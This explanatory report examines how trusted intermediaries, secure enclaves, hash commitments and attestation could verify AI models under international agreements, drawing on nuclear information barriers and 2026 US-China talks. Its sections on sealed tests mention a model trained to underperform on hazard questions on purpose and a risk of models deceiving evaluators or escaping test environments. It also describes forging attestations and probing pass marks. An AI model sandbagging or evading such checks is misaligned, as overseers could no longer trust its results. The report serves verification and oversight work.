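# Trusted intermediaries, secure enclaves and escrow for verifying AI models

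## Why a verifier might need someone in between

In proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence, a trusted intermediary is a person, organisation or machine that examines one party's secrets and reports only an agreed conclusion to another party. Intermediaries are meant to address a problem that arises with almost any rule about AI models. Suppose two rival states agree not to release a powerful new model widely until it has been tested for how much it would help someone build a weapon of mass destruction. One state announces that its model has passed. The other will want evidence, and the best evidence is the model itself, along with some proof that the tested model is the one now in use. Handing all of that over would settle the question, but it would also give the model to a rival.

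The rule comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper linked to the research institute RAND that has not yet had formal peer review. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue that, whatever the exact rule, much of the work of checking it is finding out which models, data and code a developer used, then running the agreed tests on them. These are also the three things they most want to protect from theft, so the verifier needs to look at what the other side most needs to hide.

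*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, calls this the transparency-security tradeoff and treats it as the central political obstacle to some of the agreements it studies. Arms control has a similar problem, since inspecting a warhead closely can reveal its design. With an AI model, an inspector could leave with a working copy on a storage drive, not just knowledge of the design.

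### What a rival would gain

A large language model is stored as a file of numbers. During training, a program adjusts these numbers over a vast quantity of examples to improve the model's output, and the final numbers are the model weights. Producing them can take thousands of specialised chips months, but copying them costs almost nothing. A rival with the weights can run the model on its own chips, train away the refusals that the developer built in, and search for as long as it likes for inputs that make the model misbehave. Those inputs matter a good deal if the first state's ministries rely on the same model.

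Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, partly so that a hardware failure does not force them to start again. A late checkpoint may be nearly as good as the finished model, and one from before the safety training may not refuse harmful requests at all. A competitor with the whole series could see how the model's abilities grew and what the developer changed along the way. This record of training also makes checkpoints useful to a verifier. With two checkpoints and the code and data used between them, a verifier can re-run that stretch of training and check whether it leads from the first to the second.

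The training code specifies how the model is built, the order in which it is trained on the data, and how thousands of chips share the work. Much of a developer's lead can come from methods that get more out of the same hardware. Stolen weights lose value as better models appear, but a rival can keep using a good method in later models.

Training data may be the most awkward item for a government. Some of it is ordinary text from the public web, and some the developer has bought or paid experts to write. A model for an intelligence agency may also have learned from classified documents. Even a list of the data sets can be revealing, since a model trained on sonar recordings is probably meant for finding submarines. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI in such ways and that future treaties may still have to cover these uses, so they look for verification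 methods that could work under those conditions. An adversary might also infer something more sensitive from basic information such as the location and capacity of computing equipment, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a short brief by independent scientists.

### Prover, verifier and intermediary

The prover is the party that has to show it is keeping to an agreement, and the verifier is the party that wants to know whether it is. In a mutual agreement each state is both, so a state that demands access to its rival's laboratories will probably have to grant the same access to its own.

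Without the prover's help, a verifier can still use satellite photographs of data centres and their power supplies, as well as ordinary intelligence work. According to Harack and colleagues, these methods show broadly what another state is doing but do not reliably reveal what its computers are computing. The verifier needs the prover's cooperation to learn that, and the prover has little reason to cooperate if it would lose the model by doing so. The verifier cannot simply take the prover's word either. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that holds back while its rival cheats may be at a strategic disadvantage, so states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other.

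The verifier often has secrets of its own. If the prover sees the test questions beforehand, it can train the model to do well on them, and a good set of questions about biological weapons should be kept secret in any case. So the verifier would rather not run its tests on the prover's machines, but the prover will not send its model to the verifier either. An intermediary that both sides trust could hold the model and the questions, run the tests, and pass on the result.

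Such an intermediary can take four forms:

- People: auditors or inspectors whom both sides accept examine the material under agreed terms, whether on a single visit or as embedded evaluators who work inside an AI company with continuing access.
- An institution: a standing body, for instance an international agency, employs the examiners, keeps the records and answers to more than one government.
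- A sealed machine: a computer runs a program that both sides have approved on inputs that neither shows the other, and gives out only the program's answer.
- A holder of deposits: a third party keeps weights, or the keys that unlock them, in escrow and releases them only when conditions fixed in advance come about.

A real arrangement would probably mix them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief includes among its options a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together, which would combine a sealed machine with an institution. The four also have different weaknesses. A human examiner can notice something odd that nobody thought to ask about, but can also remember what they saw, talk about it, or take a bribe. A machine does none of these things, but it checks only what it was programmed to check, and the parties have to trust whoever built it. The board considers hardware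 especially attractive where the parties cannot find an auditor they all trust, which fairly describes the United States and China.

All four share a limit, which is that an intermediary examines only what the prover brings to it. Baker and colleagues divide verification into two jobs, checking that the declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. An honest auditor with full access to a declared model can do the first job for that model and still know nothing about a second model in an undeclared data centre. Finding the second model means tracking chips, gathering intelligence and protecting whistleblowers.

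Some questions about the declared model also have no good answer, even with an intermediary, who can keep a test confidential but can't make it a better test. The UN board notes that current techniques for understanding the inner workings of advanced models are too weak to verify those workings reliably to someone else, and that even developers have trouble verifying many properties of their own models.

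### Hash commitments, enclaves and attestation

Hash commitments guard against the simplest way to cheat, which is to show the examiner a different file. A hash function turns a file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common one, gives 64 characters whether the file contains a sentence or a trillion numbers. The same file always produces the same string, and changing one digit of the file produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same string, or to recover a file of weights from its string.

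So in March a developer can compute the hash of its weights and publish it, which tells a rival almost nothing. In June it gives the weights to an intermediary, who computes the hash again and compares. If the strings match, the developer has not swapped the file in the meantime. (A short or guessable file needs one more step, since an outsider could hash every likely guess and look for a match. The developer prevents this by mixing a long random number into the file first.)

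A commitment ties the developer only to a particular file. If the developer committed to a harmless decoy in March, the same decoy will match in June. Someone still has to show that the committed file is the model people are using, and researchers have proposed secure enclaves for this, among other purposes.

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer meant to keep its contents secret even from the computer's owner. On an ordinary machine, whoever controls the operating system can read anything in memory. An enclave blocks this access, typically by encrypting its memory with keys that never leave the chip. Nvidia sells a version for its AI chips called Confidential Computing.

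Secrecy from the owner is not enough for a party on the other side of the world, who cannot see which program is running in the enclave, or whether there is an enclave at all. The chip supplies that information by attestation:

1. When a program loads, the chip computes the program's hash.
2. It signs the hash with a private key held inside the chip. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key, but only the holder of the private key can produce it.
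3. The distant party checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the hash belongs to the program it has already read and approved.
4. Only then does it send its secrets, encrypted so that nothing outside the enclave can open them.

In a two-party test, the developer sends the weights to an enclave, the tester sends the questions, and both receive the score. If the publicly deployed model also runs in an enclave, the chips there can attest to the hash of its weights, and anyone can compare that with the hash from the test. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests establishing a model's authenticity in roughly this way, by ensuring that the code and weights in the enclave are the same during evaluation as during training or deployment.

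All of this depends on the hardware root of trust, which is the private key and the chip component that holds it. Scher and Thiergart explain that when a chip reports its own location, anyone who extracts its key can make it appear to be somewhere else. A machine's owner who extracted the key could also sign an attestation for an enclave that does not exist, and then read everything the other party sends to it. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand a well-resourced state, and the UN board likewise does not expect the confidentiality of enclaves to hold against every state-level attacker. An enclave may therefore be good enough for a company and an outside tester well before it is good enough for two governments that spy on each other. Attestation also doesn't reveal mistakes in the approved program, because the chip will sign for the program even if it is faulty.

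### Where things stand in late 2026

One proposal for checks between states is that a verifier re-run part of a developer's declared work in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak it. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 paper by Yonadav Shavit for this. Their own report and the Oxford and RAND-linked ones, which circulated in 2025, survey a wider range of mechanisms and the research still to be done on them. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the mechanisms they describe need years of research first, although physical inspection can often substitute for missing technology. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computing can't be verified today but could be after about five years of serious effort, including building a data centre that both sides have checked.

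As of late November 2026, no known agreement between states uses an intermediary to check AI models. The nearest thing to a negotiation is the dialogue between the United States and China, which so far deals with other matters. At their summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* finds the two governments' statements much alike, except that the White House refers to "super intelligence" where Beijing refers to AI. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected the November talks to include an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release, which would not require either side to show the other a model.

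The disclosure problem affects even the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told the US international broadcaster VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. He said the two governments would then need a common threshold for warning each other, and he thought the channel's durability would depend on how it protects sensitive information.

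Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, in which Xi calls for more coordination against safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. It has nothing about a session of the dialogue, and neither government appears to have published a separate account of one, though officials may have met without announcing it.

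The day after the meeting, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Such an agreement would be a hard place to start, since Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as very limited today and still limited after five years of serious effort.

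## Fixing the question and the answer that may be disclosed

Before two states choose an auditor or build a sealed computer, they have to turn their rule into a question about something an intermediary can examine and decide how much of the answer the other side may learn. An intermediary sent to check what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed about military AI would not know what to examine, because the agreement, as Bessent described it, mentions no file to open, no test to run and no result that would count as a breach.

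Baker and colleagues work through several possible rules in this way. They turn a duty to disclose how much computing went into a model into a calculation from the model's design and training data. They turn a limit on military models into a limit on training data, such as a ban on weapons data. However, their methods cover only large-scale computing, and a small model may be enough for a narrow military job. They also warn that a rule like "the model scores below Y" may not capture what the governments wanted to prevent. The treaty would then fail even if the intermediary reported every score correctly.

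### An invented clause

One clause will serve as the example from here on. It is invented, and no government is known to have proposed it:

> State A may deploy no model that scores above 200 on a sealed 1,000-question hazard test.

Suppose State B wants assurance that State A is complying with a treaty. State B has written the questions, which are about making biological and chemical weapons, and has kept them from State A. A real treaty would probably bind both states, but the problems are easier to follow when only one state is being checked.

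The clause leaves out details needed to run the test. A model that refuses every question scores zero, even if it could answer them correctly. If State B cares about what the model can answer, and not just what it will answer, State A has to supply a version without the refusals. A model with web search may score higher than the same model without it, and five attempts at each question will usually produce a higher score than one. "Deploy" might mean only a public launch, or it might include use by 50,000 officials. An annex has to settle these points before the first test, because afterwards each state will know which reading suits it.

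The annex must also specify who marks the answers. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot quite close to the invented clause. The pilot ran a Google DeepMind model on secret hazard prompts from the benchmark group MLCommons inside a single enclave. Staff at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, then decrypted the model's answers and graded them. People on the testing side therefore read everything the model wrote, which State A would be unlikely to accept from State B. For the invented clause, we assume questions with short answers that a program can mark against a key.

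### What to examine

The intermediary could examine the weights, the code, the data, or the logs that record what the computers did. It needs both the weights and the code that runs them to test what the model can do. The training data shows what the model learned from. None of these shows which model the public is using, so the intermediary needs logs or attestations from the machines that serve the model to establish that.

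*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one source of logs, a "Secure Gateway Device" that would tap an AI cluster's network traffic and process it into evidence for later checks. An intermediary could compare that evidence with the work State A says it did. Under the invented clause, State B needs both a score and a link between that score and the deployed model.

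Checking a cap on training compute can require less information. By a common rule of thumb, the number of operations in a training run is about six times the number of parameters (the individual weights) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the data. A trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens give about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. The intermediary can compare this estimate with the cap and report pass or fail, provided it has evidence that the parameter and token counts are true.

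A narrow answer also suits the question of whether training data contains forbidden documents. State B supplies a secret list of these documents, and a program searches State A's training data for them. The program can easily find exact copies but may miss a translation or a loose paraphrase, so "pass" would mean only that it found no match of the agreed kind.

Even a pass-or-fail answer can depend on a judgement. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) includes a routine that re-runs a recorded piece of training inside an enclave. It returns "fail" if a file's hash is missing from the record, or if the new output differs from the recorded one by more than a set tolerance. The parties have to choose this tolerance, which is necessary because different runs can round numbers differently. Narrow questions like this are also the best candidates for zero-knowledge proofs, which may one day let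 a prover answer some of them without an intermediary.

Safety practice is harder to reduce to one answer. A program can check whether a filter ran on every request, but people have to judge whether the filter was good enough and whether staff felt able to report a problem. Intent is even harder, because the same biology model may help design a vaccine or a pathogen, and its weights won't show which the developer intended. For rules about safety practice or intent, the intermediary probably has to be a group of people who can follow up what they find and write a report. Baker and colleagues note that auditors who design new tests as they go must see intermediate results, which can leak secrets.

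### The information barrier

Nuclear inspectors faced the same difficulty with plutonium. In the 1990s the United States and Russia declared some of their weapons material surplus and considered placing it under permanent monitoring by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some of it was in classified forms, and the agency's ordinary instruments would have revealed their secrets. The two states and the agency ran the Trilateral Initiative from 1996 to 2002 to find a way to monitor the material without revealing those secrets.

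The negotiators first narrowed the question. In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea, who headed the agency's office for the project throughout, lists four levels of ambition they considered. The lowest would have covered only unclassified material, and the highest would have followed warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The negotiators settled on accepting classified material without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. Proving that would have required the agency to compare the material with secret reference patterns.

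Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, give the three attributes that the experts agreed to measure:

1. The container holds plutonium.
2. The ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as it is in weapons material.
3. The mass of plutonium is above an agreed threshold.

An information barrier separates a secret measurement from the person who receives the answer. In this design, the container goes into a shielded enclosure, where detectors measure its gamma rays and neutrons. A computer inside calculates the ratio and the mass and compares them with the thresholds. Only the yes-or-no results cross the barrier, over one-way signal lines. If the threshold is 2 kg, the inspector sees the same green light for 2.1 kg as for 6 kg. The computer has no hard drive and keeps the classified readings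 in memory that is erased when the power is cut. A "security watchdog" cuts the power if anyone breaks in.

The barrier protects the host well but the inspector poorly. *The Attribute Measurement Technique*, by MacArthur, Langner and colleagues, explains that lights too simple to reveal a secret also provide little evidence, so a box wired to show green every time would look just as convincing. To address this, the designers added an open mode that lets the inspector watch the full readings while the system measures plutonium known to be unclassified. This helps only if the detectors behave identically in both modes, so the designers sent them no signal indicating which mode was on.

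Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the diagnostic readings were unavailable, and that engineers took a long time to track them down. They suggested giving the host a private display of error codes.

A Russian-built system called the AVNG eventually put the idea into practice in June 2009 at Sarov, a closed nuclear research site. *AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, describes how American observers sat in a conference room each afternoon and watched video of that morning's measurements. To show that the video was recent, the observers handed over unpredictable objects, such as an airline baggage tag, that had to appear in it. A 3.5 kg source of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. The system shut itself down when the operators disguised an unclassified container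 as a classified one, and again when they opened the electronics room during secure operation. It reportedly behaved as designed in every test, but this account comes from the laboratories that built and paid for it.

No state has used the system to verify surplus weapons material. Mayhew (2021), in *Verification Is Possible*, attributes this mainly to a loss of political will before the technical and legal work was complete. Shea recalls that the two states were close to a model agreement in November 2001, but the new Bush administration had rejected a wider disarmament agenda that included the Initiative, and Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate plutonium deal had already drawn attention away. In 2002 the two governments declared the study a success and closed it.

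Some technical problems were still unresolved by then. Mayhew lists the cost, the conditions for treating material as permanently removed from weapons use, and who would supply and check the equipment. The parties had agreed in principle to build the equipment jointly, and Mayhew thinks they could probably have resolved all three problems with more time. The IAEA would still have to authenticate the later Russian system before using it.

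A barrier for the invented clause would work in much the same way. A sealed computer runs the 1,000 questions and shows only whether the score is above 200. For the open mode, both states can run a public model on public questions and read every answer. The comparison breaks down in one important way. Plutonium cannot change the gamma rays it gives off, but a developer can train a model to answer hazard questions badly on purpose, and the lights would then correctly report a low score.

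### Counting what an answer reveals

A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If a report can take N different forms, it reveals at most log₂ N bits on average. The calculations for State A's model are as follows.

| What State B receives | Possible forms | Upper limit |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |
| Pass, fail or cannot tell | 3 | about 1.6 bits |
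| A score from 0 to 1,000 | 1,001 | about 10 bits |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail answers | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 8 trillion bits. Even if State B received 1,000 bits a day, and every bit gave it new information about the weights, it would need about 22 million years to copy the model. Limiting the size of the answer is therefore a very good defence against theft of the weights.

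Limiting the size of the output protects small secrets less well than large ones. Baker and colleagues suggest that an output of a few kilobytes might leak an algorithm or small amounts of training data. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, enough for eight full sets of question-by-question results at 1,000 bits each. A written report of 2,000 words is roughly 12 kilobytes of plain text. English is repetitive, so the report carries less information than that, but it still has plenty of room for a small secret.

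### When a few bits are too many

Some valuable secrets can be disclosed in a few bits. Suppose State A's engineers have discovered that one of 16 known ways of arranging a model works far better than the rest. Identifying it takes only 4 bits and could save a rival months of experiments. So the parties have to consider what each question is about as well as how long the answer is.

State B could also learn more than intended by repeating questions. If it can move the pass mark between tests, it can find the exact score with ten answers by asking whether the score is above 500, then above 250 or 750, and so on. If it can change the questions, it could fill the test with 1,000 copies of one question. A consistent model would then score either 0 or 1,000, and the light would show whether the model can do one particular thing.

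Harack and colleagues raise this danger when they discuss checking a state's declared power grid against a rival's estimates. The verifier could shape the data it supplies so that permitted answers reveal the location of major power loads. The prover may also learn how much the verifier already knows. Under the invented clause, State A could submit a series of models, each trained in a different branch of chemistry, and work out from the results what the sealed test covers.

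The annex can prevent most of this by fixing the pass mark at 200, requiring State B to publish a hash commitment to its questions, rejecting duplicates, and limiting how many models State A may submit. The sealed program can enforce some limits itself. For example, Baker and colleagues suggest that it let the verifier's tests run the model but not read individual weights.

None of this reduces the information in an honest "fail". If State B was 90% sure that the model would pass, it gains about 0.15 bits of information from a pass and about 3.3 bits from a fail. The 1-bit limit is an average, so an unexpected answer can reveal more. Worse, State B learns from a fail that its rival has a model with dangerous knowledge, perhaps months before anyone outside the laboratory would have heard of it. State B may respond by trying to steal the model or by hurrying to build its own.

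One answer is to restrict who receives the result. In the method Trask and colleagues used, the parties choose in advance whether one or both of them receive it. The intermediary could send State B a certificate when a model passes, and tell only State A when one fails. State A may not deploy without a certificate, so the clause still holds. But State B loses an early warning it might badly want, and has to trust the intermediary to count the failed attempts.

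### After a fail, or no result at all

If a model fails before deployment, State A has not breached the invented clause. It either withholds the model or retrains and resubmits it. If a model already in use fails, State A has breached the clause and faces any enforcement the treaty provides.

A "cannot tell" result needs its own rule, since the program may crash, the hash of the weights may not match, or the logs may have a gap. A sensible default would be for deployment to wait while the intermediary repeats the test by a fixed deadline. State A would have a reason to break the machine if it could deploy after an inconclusive test, but if every inconclusive test blocked deployment indefinitely, State B could hold up a launch by supplying a faulty file of questions. The default would also send error codes first to the state whose secrets they might expose.

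If the repeat is inconclusive, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly intrusive steps. The verifier can ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts like those in arms control, and then investigate the doubtful site more closely. After that, the parties might let the test disclose more, or let more people inspect the material, starting with the prover's own employees. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that data centres shut down during the investigation. The parties could also agree to presume that a refusal to cooperate indicates a violation, as nuclear non-proliferation inspectors may do.

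Both states need a right to challenge the result, since State A may doubt a fail and State B may doubt a pass. But an unlimited right would make the test unreliable. Suppose the 1,000 questions are a random sample from a large pool, and State A's model can answer 21% of the pool. It should score about 210 and fail, but it will pass by chance about 23% of the time. If State A can take three fresh tests and keep the best result, its chance of passing rises to about 54%. Similarly, State B could keep asking for repeats until a model that deserves to pass failed.

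A fairer annex would allow each state one repeat and add the results together. After one repeat, the model would have answered 2,000 questions in total, with a pass mark of 400, and its chance of wrongly passing would fall to about 14%.

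## Choosing who examines

The annex to the invented clause now settles which questions State A's model must answer and how much State B may learn from the result. Someone still has to load the weights, start the sealed program, decide whether a crash was an accident, and sign the certificate. Even a sealed computer needs people to install, guard and repair it, and if State B doesn't trust those people, it has little reason to believe the result.

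### Five tests for a candidate

A good examiner would pass five tests:

- Acceptable to both sides: each state has to agree to the examiner beforehand, and go on accepting it after a result it dislikes.
- Technically able: a program can mark the 1,000 answers, but noticing that State A trained its model to fail on purpose takes people who have worked closely with such models.
- Able to keep secrets: the examiner may hold State A's weights and State B's questions at the same time, which makes it an obvious target for spies.
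- Hard to coerce: neither state should be able to change a result by threatening the examiner's budget, chip supply, legal permissions or staff.
- Lasting: the clause applies for as long as State A releases models, so the examiner has to outlive the governments that chose it.

In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren draw on earlier channels, such as the two militaries' talks on safety at sea, to find that the two governments can sustain a dialogue when it meets regularly, keeps to a narrow subject and has some value for both. An examiner with one job and a fixed timetable therefore probably has a better chance of lasting than one with a broad remit.

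Passing all five tests is hard, partly because many of the people who know advanced models best work for the developers and governments that need checking. Both sides may more readily accept a body without such ties, but it will usually be less able to do the work.

### An international agency

The usual model for an AI agency is the IAEA. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would create a similar agency. The treaty aims to stop progress towards AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, a far more ambitious goal than that of the invented clause. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and put runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ under a new Coalition Technical Body.

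Before a training run in the monitored range, a government must report all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of how many operations it will need. The body's staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of their access and protections against copying. They can refuse the run if they don't see enough. Later they can ask for checkpoints, including the finished model, and order a pause if the model's abilities worry them. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also approve the run in writing, and the inspectors may not remove data or storage devices.

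The United States and China would be the first members of the council that oversees this agency. Council members fund the agency, appoint its director-general for a four-year term, and can each veto its decisions. These powers make the agency easier for two rivals to accept, but they also let either one paralyse it. For example, the council must approve any challenge inspection (a visit to a site that another party suspects), and it acts by consensus. On a plain reading, the United States could therefore stop an inspection of an American site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the governing council votes to stop it.

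Two versions of the draft have different rules for handling secrets. In the version by Scher and colleagues, the technical body shares information about declared training runs with the United States and China to help each with its own checks. In *Article IV*, a version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the agency keeps this information to itself unless it finds a violation, in which case it gives every party enough to judge whether the violation occurred. The agency has 30 days to respond to a proposed run. If it doesn't respond in that time, the run counts as approved, unless the agency has given notice that it needs longer.

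Only an agency that must keep what it learns confidential is an intermediary in the full sense. Rival states are then told nothing and have to trust that the agency did its examination properly. If the agency shares the information instead, each rival can check for itself, but secrets are at greater risk. Both versions would let the agency ask for a copy of the finished model, so the agency's security would be very important.

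An agency can sometimes inspect sites that a rival's officials could not. Scher and colleagues note that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips and is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, still lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that includes the United States. An agency also keeps records and trained staff when governments change.

The main weakness is that no such agency exists for AI, and neither government seems close to creating one. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in remarks The Straits Times published before the Shenzhen meeting. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues against even treating the present dialogue as an arms control negotiation.

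The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals made in September 2026 by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who took part in a dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. Sisson and Jiang propose red lines around nuclear command systems, human control over the most serious cyberattacks, and a military hotline for AI incidents. As reported, their proposals include no inspection body, although "safeguards" in nuclear policy usually means IAEA inspections. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

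### A neutral state

A neutral state could host the examination on its territory and supply the guards, the judges for disputes, and perhaps the examiners. Its law could protect the examiners from arrest and from court orders to hand over what they know. A government that trades with both rivals and builds no leading models would also have little to gain from a false result.

States that are both neutral about AI and good at it are getting harder to find. In November 2026, nine countries joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which includes working together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) lists the nine as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Singapore and Qatar have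 hosted difficult talks between other countries, and China might still accept one of them as an examiner. But its foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI.

Switzerland did not sign, but its neutrality hasn't always been a guarantee either. For years, the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the Swiss cipher-machine maker Crypto AG. A small host country would also need advanced chips to run the tests. The United States restricts their export, so it could put pressure on the host without acting against the examiners directly.

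In September 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the country for a related role, telling the UN General Assembly that he wanted it to be an "honest broker" for a single set of global principles and standards on advanced AI. China is unlikely to overlook Britain's close alliance with the United States, but Britain has more relevant experience than most possible hosts, through its AI Security Institute.

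### National AI safety institutes

The British government set up the institute in 2023 to test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities and possible misuse. Companies have let it examine models before release, so its staff have practical experience that a new agency would lack. As a government body, it can also vet its employees and protect classified material.

The British institute has a budget of almost $90 million a year, according to Lee and Hedlin's October 2026 opinion article *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*. Its American counterpart, a Commerce Department centre known as CAISSI, has $15 million. Lee and Hedlin add that American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one. If the American centre had to test 59 models a year, its whole budget would come to about $250,000 per model. The British institute said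 in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical employees.

The British institute was vulnerable to political pressure despite its money and experience. In late September 2026 the White House asked American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to stop giving the institute early access to new models. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration argued that the United States should test the systems first because the developers were American, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). Kommersant, citing Politico, also reports that the companies did not object.

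British ministers lobbied against the decision, and by 11 October the White House had reversed it. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* attributes the news to the Telegraph and presents the reversal as a softer line on international safety work. The episode is still a poor sign for the coercion test, because the White House got its way with only a request to the companies, even though the affected institute belonged to an ally.

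A network of national institutes might withstand more pressure than one institute. Several governments and the European Union launched one in November 2024, and its members have run joint tests, which could help them agree on methods. But China was not a founding member, and its government probably sees the network largely as a group of American partners. In an agreement between the United States and China, the institutes may be more useful for supplying test methods and trained people than for examining models.

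### What China's institutions can do

Chinese regulators already have considerable powers of inspection, and at least on paper, the Chinese government can demand more from its developers than the American government can. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that companies offering generative AI to the public in mainland China may have to complete security assessments and filings before launch. He said regulators can also inspect the training data, its labelling and the algorithms. Lee and Hedlin note that no American federal law specifically requires developers to report dangerous capabilities to the government.

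Those duties apply only if a company provides a public service. If State A had China's rules, its regulator could examine a public chatbot but might not have similar power over a model that only 50,000 officials use. Zhao also doubts that releasing a model's weights for anyone to download clearly counts as providing a service.

Independent evaluators have no right to continuing access inside Chinese AI developers. Version 3.0 of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from a national standards committee, recommends that developers validate safety during training, and it lists the risk that models will deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. But the framework is non-binding, and the binding rules give access to regulators instead of independent evaluators. Zhao attributes the difference from American proposals partly to this style of regulation and partly to China's position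 in the AI race.

The second reason deserves some sympathy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedded evaluators in an essay that also called for blocking chip sales to China and preventing the theft of model weights. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether the inspections were meant for safety or for keeping America ahead. When reporters asked China's foreign ministry about calls to slow AI development, its spokesman said that threat narratives and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. Zhao reads this as an objection to Amodei's framing rather than a position on any particular mechanism.

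Other Chinese commentators are more open to cooperation. An article from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) argues that no country can manage some of the gravest AI risks alone, and that AI safety should be an important topic in high-level talks with the United States. Another CISS article warns that strategic competition could overshadow the dialogue unless both governments align their policies with their stated aims.

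China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing institutions that represents China abroad and advises the government. It includes Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. As of June 2025 it did not appear to be set up to test advanced models. It could help negotiate an annex and suggest Chinese experts, but another body would have to do the examining.

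Finding that body is difficult. Lee and Hedlin report that several Chinese agencies share authority over AI companies and that some lack technical skill, while many of the most experienced specialists work at private research institutes that cannot demand access to a model. The government clearly has authority over the laboratories, since it has sent officials to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle for AI Model Supremacy*, thinks China could easily adapt its existing review of AI-generated content to cover safety. The Chinese state would still be vouching for Chinese models, however, and the United States would want some way to check the review.

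### Non-profits and audit firms

Non-profit evaluators can assemble specialists quickly, and no government directs their daily work. AVERI's grading work in the Google DeepMind pilot shows that a non-profit can take part in a secret test. But a non-profit has no power to enter a laboratory that refuses it, and it must obey its home country's laws. An American evaluator would have trouble convincing Beijing that it could resist a request from the White House, when American companies with far more money failed to do so.

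Pairing an American non-profit with a Chinese one would make the examiners easier to accept. The Chinese developer Z.ai and the safety organisation Concordia AI have begun work on a framework that sorts models by how safe they are to release. As Lee and Hedlin describe it, models in the middle category get a staged release, structured access for authorised researchers, or access only through the developer's servers while evaluators study the weights. The authorised researchers might one day work alongside foreign colleagues. Both non-profits would still depend on donors, contracts and their governments' goodwill, which makes them a weak basis for a treaty that has to last decades.

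Large accounting firms are sturdier because they have handled confidential papers for generations, and the biggest have member firms in both the United States and China. But they would have to hire or borrow people who understand AI models, and the company under examination usually chooses and pays its auditor. Although the member firms share a brand, the Chinese one is a separate business under Chinese law. If Beijing forbids it to send a file abroad, the American firm cannot overrule the order.

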